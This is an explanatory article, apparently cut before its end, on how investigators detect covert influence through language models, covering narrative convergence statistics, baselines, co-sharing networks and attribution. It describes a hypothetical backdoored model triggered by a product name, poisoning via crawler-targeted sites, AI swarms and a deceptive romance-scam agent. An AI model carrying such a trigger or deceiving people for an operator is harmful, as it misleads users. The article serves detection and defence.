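# Detecting covert influence through language models: converging narratives, hidden triggers and hidden markers

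## What an investigation looks for and what it has to show

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models, and many people now use them to draft messages and look things up. Anyone who wants to sway opinion secretly can therefore do so through text that models help to write or through the answers that models give. Platform safety teams, AI companies, academics, journalists and intelligence agencies all try to detect this. They usually start from something small, such as a run of similar comments or a chatbot that gives odd answers on one subject.

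Much of their work concerns influence operations, which are organised efforts to change what an audience believes or does while hiding who is behind them. Definitions differ on whether concealment is required. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) requires the actors to conceal their identity or intentions. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) requires only a coordinated set of activities that serves the influencer's goal, a definition that, read literally, would include ordinary advertising.

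### How a model arrives at an answer

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token based on all the text so far. After "The new dam will", the token "bring" might get 20%, "provide" 15% and "displace" 2%. The software draws one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Two people who type the same question can therefore get different wording and sometimes a different conclusion. One bad answer proves little, so an investigator has to measure how often bad answers come up.

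Training sets those probabilities. Developers run the model on a very large collection of text and repeatedly adjust its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, so that the actual next token becomes slightly more probable. Further training, called fine-tuning, uses selected examples and ratings of answers to make the model behave like an assistant. Every copy of the model has the same weights, so it also contains whatever training left in them.

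A system prompt has a narrower reach. It is a set of standing instructions that an operator, such as a shop with a help bot, gives the model and that users normally do not see. The software puts these instructions before the user's question, so they shift that product's answers for as long as the operator keeps them. With web retrieval, the software searches for relevant pages and adds passages from them to the text that the model continues. A planted page can change an answer without changing the model's weights, and the effect can disappear once the search stops returning the page.

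### Three routes

People can use a model to write the messages. Suppose a mining company wants a water permit. Its consultant asks a chatbot for 400 letters in the voices of local farmers, teachers and pensioners, and sends them to the regulator under invented names. Nobody has tampered with the model. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a more automated version, the AI swarm, in which AI-controlled accounts keep up lasting identities and coordinate with little human oversight.

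Someone can also alter what a model tells other people. Suppose a pesticide maker's contractor fine-tunes a freely available model and offers it to farmers. The model gives sound advice, except that whenever a question names the maker's product, it assures the farmer that the product cannot hurt bees. This is a backdoor, a behaviour trained into a model that appears only under a particular condition. The trigger is the word, phrase, topic or context that sets off the backdoor, in this case the product's name. The contractor could have produced the same answer in other ways. One is poisoning, which means planting material in training data to change what a model learns. A line in a system prompt would produce the answer in one chatbot, and a few dozen planted web pages might produce it in any chatbot whose search finds them.

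Schroeder and colleagues point to pro-Kremlin sites that duplicate articles across hundreds of domains and draw few human visitors. They infer that the sites are meant mainly for the crawlers that collect text for language models. This inference about the sites' purpose is reasonable, but only tests on models can show whether any model absorbed the material.

In the last route, nobody intends the influence. Suppose a town is considering a charge on cars that enter the centre, and 3,000 residents separately ask the same chatbot to help them write to the council. Its training has unintentionally left the model inclined to put clean air first and small shops last. The council receives many letters with the same arguments in the same order, each from a real person who meant it. Many copies of one model have tilted the correspondence, and a test of similarity could easily rank these letters alongside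 the mining consultant's.

### Six questions that reports run together

The two heaps of letters differ in ways that matter a great deal to the regulator and the council, and it takes several separate questions to bring the differences out:

- Are the texts more alike than one would expect?
- Are the accounts, sites or senders acting together?
- Did a model write the texts?
- Which model?
- Who directed the effort, if anyone did?
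- Did it change what anybody believes or does?

Investigators look for likeness between narratives, which are claims or storylines that a reader can recognise across texts with different wording. Narrative convergence is a rise in how many separate sources tell the same narrative, or in how similarly they tell it. It differs from coordination, in which accounts or sites act together by arrangement rather than reacting alike to the same event.

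Researchers have not always distinguished similarity from coordination. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) surveys 125 papers and lists ten working definitions of coordination. One is "unexpected, suspicious, or exceptional similarity" between users, and another is a "surprising lack of independence". Researchers who use such a definition measure similarity and call it coordination. The survey itself uses "coordination" broadly enough to include people who converge on a topic without a plan or an organiser.

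Coordination is also different from deception. Mannocci and colleagues recount that in June 2020 teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then cancel. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against this as "coordinated inauthentic behavior", its term for networks that mislead people using fake accounts, because the teenagers had used none. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) gives the opposite example of one ill-intentioned person with one fake account, who deceives people without coordinating with anyone.

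Close reading seldom settles whether a model wrote a text. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people identified AI text with only 50 to 52% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. Investigators therefore also look for hidden markers, which are machine-readable traces that readers don't notice. Some are simple, such as invisible characters. A watermark is a subtler marker, a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that someone with the secret key can detect.

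Attribution is a judgement, made with a stated confidence, about which model, person or organisation caused an observed influence. Smith and colleagues distinguish between identifying only the country where the actors work, identifying an organisation, tying that organisation to a government, and naming the individuals and the authority they acted under. An attribution to "Russia" or "China" in a headline could rest on any of these.

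An influence operation's effect is the hardest thing to show, and often nobody has shown it. Schroeder et al. cite research on Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Simulations have produced larger effects. He et al. put 80 AI agents into a discussion with 200 simulated people, and the share opposed to capitalism ended 33.2 percentage points higher than it did without the agents. The same set-up moved opposition to feminism by half a percentage point. The simulated people were also language models, so the experiment shows how models influence one another, which may or may not resemble how voters behave.

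In an investigation from August 2026, OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts, very likely Russian in origin, whose operators had used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting a supposed research institute in Israel. The articles on the institute's website did not come from OpenAI's models, and 34 of the 36 that investigators sampled were copies of work published elsewhere. Online traces suggested that a handful of real people in Israel may also have represented the institute, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. Typical posts drew few views. The evidence therefore showed that ChatGPT wrote the posts, but not that a Russian AI campaign had built the institute or misled the public.

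Covert influence operations can also publish text written by people. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) describes a Russian campaign in Latin America whose operators used ChatGPT behind the scenes. Local employees, who apparently did not know whom they worked for, wrote much of what the campaign's front organisation published. Even a perfect detector of AI text would have missed the operation if it had checked only those employees' articles.

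### Baselines, errors and odds

Most of these questions require a comparison with a baseline, the similarity or behaviour to expect when the suspected cause is absent. For the letters to the mining regulator, letters about other water permits in the region would make a fair baseline. Compared with a random sample of the region's post, almost any set of letters about one permit would look coordinated.

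A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if the baseline explanation were true. Suppose an investigator scores the 400 letters for similarity, then scores 999 equally large sets from ordinary permit disputes, and seven of those sets score at least as high. Counting the suspect set as well, p = 8/1,000, or 0.008. If the 999 sets are a fair comparison, this means that ordinary disputes rarely produce letters this similar, not that the letters have a 0.8% chance of being innocent. Choosing a fair comparison is a weak point in the field, because research on coordination still lacks well-defined null models, the formal baselines to test against, as Mannocci and colleagues find. Wide searches also produce false alarms. An investigator who checks 500 innocent topics and reports every p-value below 0.01 should expect about five.

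To get from a test result to a probability of guilt takes three more quantities. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that a test flags. The base rate is the share of real cases in the population, before anyone runs a test. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the suspicion is right, divided by its probability if the suspicion is wrong. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, joins them:

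odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a detector flags 90% of model-written comments and 1% of human ones. A model-written comment is then 90 times as likely to be flagged as a human one, which gives a flag a likelihood ratio of 90. If models wrote 100 of the 10,000 comments on a forum, the detector would flag 90 of those and 99 of the 9,900 human ones, so the probability that a flagged comment is model-written would be about 48%. If models wrote only 1 comment in 1,000, that probability would be about 8%.

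A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again. If it is ten times as likely to appear with a model-written comment as with a human-written one, odds of 90 to 99 become 900 to 99, a probability of about 90%. This calculation is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent among model-written comments and also among human-written ones. Two detectors that react to the same bland phrasing provide little more evidence than one, so multiplying their ratios overstates how strongly the evidence points to a model.

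Some evidence barely changes the odds. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) argues this about posts by AI agents, programs that act online on someone's behalf. Any post that an agent produced on its own could also have come from an operator's private instructions, which outsiders never see. This proves that directed and undirected posts can be identical, but not that both explanations are equally probable. According to the paper, populations of agents may still differ even where single posts do not.

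### Who can see what

How much an investigator can establish depends heavily on access. The table shows the usual situation. One organisation can fit several rows, such as a company that runs both a social network and a chatbot.

| Investigator | Normally sees | Normally does not see | Can best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside researcher | Public posts and pages, website registration records, a chatbot's replies to test questions | Login data, private messages, the prompts behind a text | Whether texts are unusually alike; whether a chatbot's answers lean one way |
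| Platform | IP addresses, account histories and exact timing on its own service | Activity on other services; the prompts behind a post | Whether accounts act together |
| Model provider | Prompts and outputs that it has kept, account details, its own training records and any watermark key | Use of rival models, or of copies that people run themselves | Whether its model wrote a text, and what the user asked for |
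| Holder of the weights | The learned numbers and the calculations inside the model | Who else runs a copy and what they ask it; often the training data | Whether the model contains a backdoor |

Outside researchers see the least. *IO Factory* (2026) notes that they may not see how a campaign's accounts connect across platforms and over time, and Smith and colleagues add that platforms restricted researchers' data access further in 2024 and 2025. Still, in *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023), Microsoft expected most of its threat analysts' attributions to rest on public material alone. If a chatbot's maker keeps the weights private, outsiders can run only black-box tests, which use just the model's inputs and outputs. If the maker publishes the weights, any researcher can have the access shown in the bottom row of the table, but the maker can no longer see what people do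 with their copies.

A platform knows far more about its accounts than outsiders do, and they often have to rely on what it tells them. In October 2026, X suspended more than 13,000 accounts over three suspected foreign operations. Khaama Press' *X Suspends More Than 13,000 Accounts* (2026) notes that the company gave neither detailed evidence nor a breakdown by country.

Model providers are the only ones in the table who can read the request itself. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that operators may use different companies' models at different stages of their work, so one provider's logs can hold only part of the operation. What operators type is also not always true. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that operators in the Latin American case asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could claim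 credit for, even where they had played no part.

The targets of an operation may see the least evidence of who runs it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a romance-scam agent that talks to hundreds of victims, each of whom sees only the persona it presents and has no direct way to trace it to an operator. Intelligence agencies can also draw on intercepted communications and human sources. Financial records, when available, often provide the strongest link to whoever is in control. Smith and colleagues point out that getting these records usually requires a company's cooperation or legal powers, so most public investigations go ahead without them.

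## Measuring whether narratives converge more than expected

Suppose the town with the planned car charge announces a start date, and 80 accounts opened after the announcement soon publish 200 posts against the charge. Many of the posts claim that the cameras' real purpose is to track residents. An analyst suspects that the new accounts are pushing the same message. Posts about the same charge will be somewhat alike anyway, so she has to find out how much likeness the subject alone would produce and whether these posts are more alike than that.

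### From posts to similarity scores

The analyst starts by writing the narrative down in a sentence, with rules for which posts count as expressing it. For "The cameras exist to track residents", the rules would include a post about "spying on wheels" but exclude a complaint about the cost. Two people should apply the rules to the same sample of posts without conferring, because frequent disagreement means that the rules are too vague to count with. It also helps to write the rules before seeing which posts look alike. Otherwise the analyst will tend to select those posts, and their similarity will partly result from the selection.

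Next she collects everything the chosen sources published in the period and filters it afterwards, because a platform's own search may favour some posts over others. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) did this with six Telegram channels in *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*. They downloaded all the messages, then kept those that matched a list of English and Russian keywords. They also searched nine Reddit communities, but Reddit's search returned nothing for four of the six events they studied, so the results for those four events are based only on Telegram. The empty search results don't show that the Reddit communities were silent about those events.

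Then she removes copies. If 30 local news sites run one agency report, they add 435 pairs of nearly identical texts, which are not evidence that 30 writers reached the same view. Exact copies are easy to find. To find lightly edited ones, software can list every five-word sequence in each text, then divide the number of sequences two texts share by the number of distinct sequences across both. A result near 1 means the texts are nearly identical. Reposts, long quotations and form-letter paragraphs need the same treatment. She should keep one version of each text and a record of who posted the others, since the copying may later be evidence of coordination.

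A program called an embedding model turns each remaining text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so "they want to spy on us" should land near "this is surveillance, not clean air", although the two share hardly any words. The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists, a and b:

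cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖), where ‖a‖ = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

The cosine similarity of the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Lists that point the same way score 1, and unrelated texts usually score close to 0. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. For n texts, the analyst computes the score for all n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

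Software can then sort the texts into clusters, groups whose members are closer to one another than to the rest. Someone still has to read each cluster to judge whether it represents a narrative, and the number of clusters depends heavily on the settings. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, ran one common clustering program on chatbots' metaphors about 12 topics. The program found a median of about 32 clusters per topic when the minimum cluster size was five, and four when it was 50. Any claim that posts "fall into three narratives" should therefore include the settings used and, ideally, the results for a few others.

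Similarity scores also pick up features unrelated to narrative. Antonakaki and Ioannidis combined four measures (range of vocabulary, bursts of posting, repeated phrases and similarity of meaning) into one coordination score. Rybar, a pro-Russian Telegram channel, scored highest on similarity of meaning but came last on the combined score for every event. It posts in Russian, which gave it a wide measured vocabulary and almost no phrases in common with the English-language channels. Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that no single measure is enough. Their result suggests that the combined score also partly measures which language a channel posts in. It is safer to compare texts within one language, or to translate the suspect and comparison texts in the same way.

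### Choosing a baseline

The analyst now needs a baseline to compare the scores with. The usual baselines rule out different innocent explanations, so her choice depends on which explanation she most needs to exclude.

Earlier posts on the same topic can serve as a baseline because they come from the same platform and often from the same people. If the similarity between residents' posts averaged 0.55 for traffic in spring and 0.70 for the charge in autumn, local habits of speech are unlikely to explain the rise. The announcement of the charge could explain it, because everyone now has the same news to discuss. Antonakaki and Ioannidis set up this comparison for events with a clear date. Messages before the date give the normal level, the next 14 days form the acute period, and later messages show how the narrative spreads.

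A baseline drawn from other sources on the same event controls for the effect of the news. In the town's case, these sources could be 240 established accounts that also oppose the charge and posted in the same weeks. This is probably the best baseline for the analyst, but if some of the established accounts belong to the same campaign, they raise the baseline and make the new accounts look more ordinary than they are.

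Independent answers to the same question come closest to showing what people write when nobody influences them. A council consultation with a fixed question and postal replies might provide some. Such answers are hard to find online, where people read one another's answers before writing their own. An analyst can get a different baseline by putting the question to a chatbot many times, which shows how alike the texts would be if everyone had used that chatbot.

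To track convergence over time, the analyst can chart, for each week, the share of active sources that tell the narrative and the average similarity between those sources. Shares are better than counts because a big news week raises the count of everything. She also has to keep the same rules, sources and embedding model throughout, because changing any of them can produce a jump. A peak that fades with the news fits an ordinary reaction. If the narrative keeps gaining sources after the coverage stops, something else is sustaining it, perhaps a campaign or only a slow rumour.

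### Artificial Hivemind and the missing human baseline

A dispute about chatbots shows how much can depend on the baseline. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 real requests that have many acceptable answers, such as requests for a metaphor or a motto. They put 100 of these to more than 70 models, sampling 50 answers to each request from each model with settings that allow a good deal of randomness. They computed the average cosine similarity between answers to the same request.

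Within a single model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models gave the same motto word for word. Randomly paired answers scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues concluded that models repeat themselves and that different models also converge on similar ideas. The similarity between models matters most to an investigator, because people who use different companies' chatbots may produce similar texts without sharing a tool or an author.

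Schaeffer and colleagues object that randomly paired answers are too easy a baseline. A random pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about extra oxygen in the air, which share no subject or vocabulary. Almost any two answers to the same request would be more alike, whoever wrote them. The researchers therefore built a harder baseline from pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief.

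They sorted responses from 43 of the original models by idea in two ways. When they clustered the embeddings of answers to 50 requests, pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. When a language model read the answers to 15 requests and labelled their ideas, the median was 0.70 and 20% exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That rate is still 1.9 to 3.1 times as high as the rate for different-idea pairs, which are the harder baseline.

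That remaining gap is difficult to interpret because the harder baseline leaves out every pair of answers that shares an idea. Any collection in which some answers repeat an idea will probably exceed that baseline, even one written by people. The disagreement is about whether models repeat ideas more than people do, and neither paper has the human answers needed to settle it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with crowdsourced answers but suspected that language models had written most of them. They also could not tell whether models share a writing style that makes their answers on one topic look more alike than people's would.

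Models do concentrate on some ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the original answers about time, 90% contained the river metaphor. But they point out that people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may reflect a human habit. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes its random pairs as "only a reference for the similarity scale, not a matched baseline", which concedes the narrower point about the comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim to have shown that there is no effect.

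Their data also show that cosine similarity is only a rough test of shared ideas. About 73% of the time, a random pair of answers that share an idea has a higher cosine than a random pair that do not, compared with 50% by chance. An analyst who wants to know whether posts make the same claim should use the cosine to decide where to look, then read a sample of the posts and label their claims.

### Two hundred posts and 19,900 pairs

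The analyst's 200 posts make 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, only about 0.05% of random pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of same-request pairs with different ideas. At those rates, her posts would contain about ten such pairs if they were unrelated, and about 4,000 to 6,400 if they answered one request with different ideas. If she finds 5,000, that is far more than she would expect from unrelated texts, but about what she would expect from texts that answer one request with different ideas.

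These percentages come from chatbots' answers, so they only illustrate the size of the problem. They also vary greatly by subject. With the clustering method, the typical similarity between different ideas ranged from 0.26 for one request to 0.90 for another. A fixed threshold of 0.8 would therefore miss similar ideas on some subjects and count nearly all ideas as similar on others. The analyst needs rates from posts about the charge, which the 240 established accounts can supply.

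The pairs also overlap, which can make an excess look more significant than it is. Suppose she expects 32% of them, or 6,368, to exceed 0.8 and finds 6,700. If the pairs were independent, chance would seldom move the count by more than about 130, so an excess of 332 would look decisive. But each post belongs to 199 pairs. If one author opens 30 posts with the same slogan, all 435 pairs among those posts may exceed 0.8, when about 139 would have done so anyway. That author's habit would then account for about 296 of the 332 extra pairs.

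The analyst can correct this by counting authors instead of pairs of posts. She drops pairs of posts by the same account and averages the scores for each pair of accounts, so that every account has equal weight however often it posts. The 80 new accounts form 3,160 pairs. Suppose their scores average 0.74, and the scores for pairs of established accounts average 0.70.

A permutation test estimates how often a difference of at least 0.04 would arise by chance if new accounts posted no differently from the rest. It randomly labels 80 of the 320 accounts "new", keeping each account's posts together, and recomputes the difference between the groups. It does this 9,999 times. If 250 of the shuffles give a difference of at least 0.04, then p = (250 + 1) / (9,999 + 1), or about 0.025. This is suggestive evidence, but far weaker than the calculation that treated pairs as independent would have implied.

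To see how precise the 0.04 is, she can resample the accounts. The computer draws 80 accounts from the new ones and 240 from the established ones, allowing repeats, and recomputes the difference. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results give a plausible range for the difference. She has to leave out pairs in which an account is compared with its own duplicate, since these would score 1 and inflate the average.

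A shuffling test can still mislead if the comparison is bad. If the new accounts mostly reply to one article and the established ones do not, the test will detect the article's influence. Accounts that argue in the same thread also influence one another, so in that case it is better to shuffle whole threads. If the analyst had found the 200 posts by searching for similar wording, almost any test would confirm that they are similar. She avoided this problem by choosing the accounts by their opening date. When similar wording is what first raises suspicion, she can write down the narrative and test posts that appear later.

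One person may also run ten of the accounts, and the test would count that person ten times. The timing of posts and links between the accounts can help detect this, but they are separate evidence from the test.

### Convergence without a campaign

If the new accounts turn out to be more alike than the established ones, a common event is unlikely to explain the difference, because both groups reacted to the same announcement. They might still share a common source, such as a motoring club's newsletter that warned members about the cameras and led some of them to open accounts to complain.

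People rarely say where they got an argument, so the analyst has to look for details that only one source could have supplied, such as a misquoted clause of the scheme, and trace them to the earliest text. She can also delete the borrowed passages and recompute the similarity. If it falls to the expected level, the newsletter explains the excess, but she still wouldn't know whether anyone had organised the members to repeat it. Chatbots that search the web can also repeat one page's claim, whether or not somebody planted the page.

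Narratives may also converge because many people used the same assistant. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) ran a controlled experiment in which people wrote essays alone or with a model's help. One of the models was InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Essays written with it were more alike than solo essays on 8 of 10 topics, at the 5% significance level. Their key points were also significantly more alike on 6 of the 10 topics, so the effect went beyond phrasing.

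The experiment is good evidence that a shared assistant can make people's writing converge without anybody intending it. The exact p-values should be read with some caution, because the tests treated the essays' similarity scores as independent, although each score depends on the other essays. Schaeffer and colleagues cite several other studies that raise the same concern about convergence. The title of one, by Doshi and Hauser (2024), states that generative AI "reduces the collective diversity of novel content". The analyst can't use these findings to subtract a fixed amount from her own scores, because assistants have changed since these experiments and the effect may differ between essays and short angry posts.

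She can estimate the amount for her own case. Volunteers who dislike the charge could each write a post with a popular assistant, using whatever instructions they like. If their posts are as similar to each other as the new accounts' posts are, the assistant is enough to explain the wording. That would not rule out a campaign, which could have used the same assistant. She should also look for anything the assistant does not supply. If 60 posts repeat the same wrong figure for the number of cameras, and none of the volunteers' posts contains it, those 60 probably share a source.

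A low similarity score does not rule out covert influence either, because an operator can ask for variety. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor and tried five rewordings of the request, including an instruction to write as a poet known for startling images. Measured diversity rose, and with the strongest rewordings the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers they could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not change significantly, though they could also classify fewer of the answers. Rewording may therefore lower a cosine similarity score more easily than it hides the similarity from someone who labels the claims.

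### The "spiral" personas

Models may also have recurring themes of their own, which would lead unconnected users to post similar things. This may have happened in 2025, when many Reddit users began posting texts in which a chatbot described itself as awakened. The texts focused on spirals, recursion and a "Flame" of self-awareness, and often contained alchemical symbols. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes a manual search through "hundreds if not thousands" of accounts. Lopez found almost nothing of this kind before January 2025, a few cases in the following months and a sharp rise at the start of April. Most cases seemed to begin with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. If the users had no contact with one another, the model would be the obvious common cause.

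But many of them were in contact, gathering in the same forums and sharing "seed" prompts, short texts written to bring out such a persona. In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with one. Lopez tried several seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half worked. A shared prompt explains similar personas just as a shared press release explains similar news reports. Lopez's March 2026 follow-up, CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, states that the behaviour usually seemed to arise spontaneously but gives no count to support this.

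Another weakness is that Lopez searched for accounts that fit a pattern, so the accounts found were bound to fit it. There was no comparison group, such as GPT-4o users who discussed consciousness but never mentioned spirals. The follow-up reports that about 30% of cases led to a project, such as a manifesto or a new forum, but that figure describes the accounts Lopez found, not chatbot users in general. About half of the tracked accounts stopped such posts after OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, which fits the idea that the model sustained them. Online enthusiasms also fade on their own, however, so only a comparison group could distinguish the two explanations.

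Some other evidence does point to the models. According to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?*, Lopez induced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ends in August 2024, so it cannot have learned the behaviour from the posts of 2025. However, inducing a theme deliberately is much easier than showing that it appears unprompted. CivAI also reports that Anthropic, when testing its Claude Opus 4 model, found that conversations between AIs drifted towards mysticism, and quotes a message full of spiral symbols. No forum user was steering those conversations, so they are better evidence of a built-in tendency, but one quoted message cannot show how often spirals came up.

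*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) adds evidence from users' conversations. Belief in the AI's sentience recurs across its cases, and several also involve rituals. The "spirals" in its title are delusions that deepen as a conversation goes on, not the spiral symbol. The study therefore supports the broader theme of AI sentience but not the spiral imagery. Because it deals with delusional conversations, it cannot show how common either is among ordinary users.

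The evidence is fairly good that a recognisable set of themes spread among some GPT-4o users in 2025, moderate that the models contributed a general drift towards mysticism, and weak that unconnected users independently arrived at near-identical personas. A better test would be to hold the same long conversations with several models, using fresh accounts and no seeds, and have raters count the spiral themes without knowing which model wrote each text. If the themes turned up often with one model and rarely with the others, an investigator who found hundreds of accounts repeating them would have much less reason to look for an organiser.

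## Testing whether accounts or sites act together

The analyst in the town with the planned car charge has found that the 80 new accounts write more alike than the 240 established ones. A newsletter or a popular chatbot could explain that. But if one team runs some of the accounts, they will probably also share other habits, such as posting the same obscure links, reusing the same pictures or becoming active in the same minutes. She can test for these without judging what the posts claim.

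### Linking accounts that share rare traces

Most tests begin with a trace, which is any action that several accounts can have in common, such as posting the same link, image or nearly identical text, reposting the same message, or posting in the same minute. The analyst lists the accounts that left each trace and links every two that share one, producing a co-sharing network. The method also works for websites, where the trace might be a copied article or a shared advertising account.

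A shared trace means little if half the town left it, so rare traces should count for more. One common weight is ln(N/n), where N is the number of accounts in the collection and n is the number that left the trace. Suppose that five of the 320 accounts, A to E, posted these links:

| Link | Accounts that posted it, out of 320 | Weight | Which of the five posted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council's notice | 160 | ln 2 = 0.69 | A, B, D, E |
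| A newspaper report | 80 | ln 4 = 1.39 | C, D, E |
| A page on a little-known website | 5 | ln 64 = 4.16 | A, B, C |
| A map of camera positions | 4 | ln 80 = 4.38 | A, B, C |

A and C share two links, and so do D and E, so a plain count would give both pairs the same score. With the weights, A and C score 4.16 + 4.38 = 8.54, while D and E score only 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. A and B score 9.23, B and C score 8.54, and none of the other six pairs scores above 1.39. If the analyst keeps only the lines between pairs that score above 5, A, B and C form a triangle, and D and E have no lines.

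The triangle could be three members of the motoring club who clicked on the same two links in its newsletter. So she next has to check when the accounts were created, what else they post and whether they share anything that the newsletter can't explain, such as the timing of their posts.

Matches in timing also need to be compared with the number expected by chance. If two accounts each post ten times a day at random moments, they should post in the same minute about 10 × 10 / 1,440 = 0.07 times a day, or twice in 30 days. If both owners post only between six and ten in the evening, their posts fall within just 240 minutes, and the expected number rises to about 12. Twelve matches in a month would therefore be remarkable only if the accounts posted throughout the day.

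Busy accounts cause a similar problem because they often match one another simply by posting so much. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) encountered this with Telegram channels in *TeleTwin*. Their first tests used raw counts of matching posts and ranked large news channels above the campaigns they were looking for. They then divided each pair's count by √(nᵢ × nⱼ), where nᵢ and nⱼ are the two channels' total posts. Two channels with 400 posts each and 20 matches would score 0.05, while two with 40 posts each and 12 matches would score 0.30.

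The choice of threshold matters as much as the weights. For tweets about the 2019 British election, *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) relied on a method that compares influential users and keeps the pairs with the top 1% of similarity scores. The town's 320 accounts form 51,040 pairs, so this rule would keep about 510 of them even if nobody had coordinated. It is safer to shuffle the posted links among the accounts many times, without changing how many links each account posted or how many accounts posted each link, and keep only the pairs whose weights are rarely reached in the shuffled data.

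One filter setting may not suit every operation. *Unmasking the web of deceit*, a study of 49 million tweets from six countries, found that the usual ways of filtering networks of linked accounts do not consistently pick out the accounts that drive operations. An analyst should therefore try several traces and thresholds and report every result, including null results.

### Learning which signs matter

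A co-sharing network works only if the analyst picks a trace that the operation left. Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024), in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, instead start with several weak signs and use a statistical model to find which ones matter. The method is unsupervised, meaning it needs no examples of known operations to learn from.

The method flags an account if it has no profile description, has posted fewer than 100 tweets in total, posts a text that several accounts repeat many times, uses unusual posting software or averages more than 100 tweets a day. Many innocent accounts have one of these flags, so the method also looks at which narratives an account promotes, using hashtags as a rough stand-in. It selects the 40 hashtags whose users have flags at the most anomalous rates, and gives more weight to a hashtag with 100 flagged users out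 of 200 than to one with a single flagged user out of two.

The model then sorts the accounts into four groups. It assumes that one group is very large and behaves like the population as a whole. The other three are small, and flags and hashtags may be far more common in them. For each account the model applies Bayes' rule:

P(group | flags, hashtags) ∝ P(flags, hashtags | group) × P(group)

It estimates the groups' habits and the accounts' memberships together, from the same data.

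A single flag and a single hashtag are not enough to identify an account as part of an operation. In one of the Chinese operations in the study, about 98% of accounts had no profile description, compared with 21% of other accounts, and 93% used #xinjiang, compared with 12%. If the two signs are independent, the likelihood ratio for an account with both is (98/21) × (93/12), or about 36. But only about 0.3% of the accounts on that topic belonged to an operation, so an account with both signs would have only about a 10% chance of belonging to one. Identifying accounts more reliably requires the other flags and hashtags, and the unusual combinations of them.

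Smith, Ehrett and Warren tested it on five operations that Twitter had exposed, three from China, one from Iran and one from Russia. They mixed the operations' tweets with ordinary ones on four topics and counted how many of the operations' accounts the model found. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to an operation, and recall is the share of the operation's accounts that the detector flags. A stricter threshold usually raises precision but lowers recall, so the scores below average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores the operation's share of all accounts, which the researchers call the naive baseline.

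| Topic | Naive baseline | Flags alone | Hashtags alone | Both | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang, 2021 | 0.0030 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 300 times |
| Hong Kong, 2020 | 0.0021 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 300 times |
| US election debates, 2020 | 0.00053 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 580 times |
| Black Lives Matter, 2016 | 0.0017 | 0.0055 | 0.083 | 0.13 | 76 times |

Combining the signs clearly helps. On Hong Kong, the flags and the hashtags scored 0.13 each and 0.63 together. The version published in *EPJ Data Science* in 2025 adds that the method did much better than two existing unsupervised methods on all four topics.

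The scores are more informative than the gains of 76 to 580 times over random guessing. The gain was largest on the debates, where the score was only 0.31, because the operation was so small that a random guess would almost never have found it. On Black Lives Matter, a 76-fold gain still left a score of 0.13, so most of the accounts on an analyst's list would usually have been innocent. Better fitting would not have fully solved this, because the model reached only 0.49 on that topic even when the researchers trained it on the correct answers.

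The results also varied substantially from one run to the next, so the researchers averaged 20 runs for three of the topics and 40 for Black Lives Matter. Anyone who published a list of accounts from a single run might accuse people whom another run would not flag.

### A coordination score without a test against known operations

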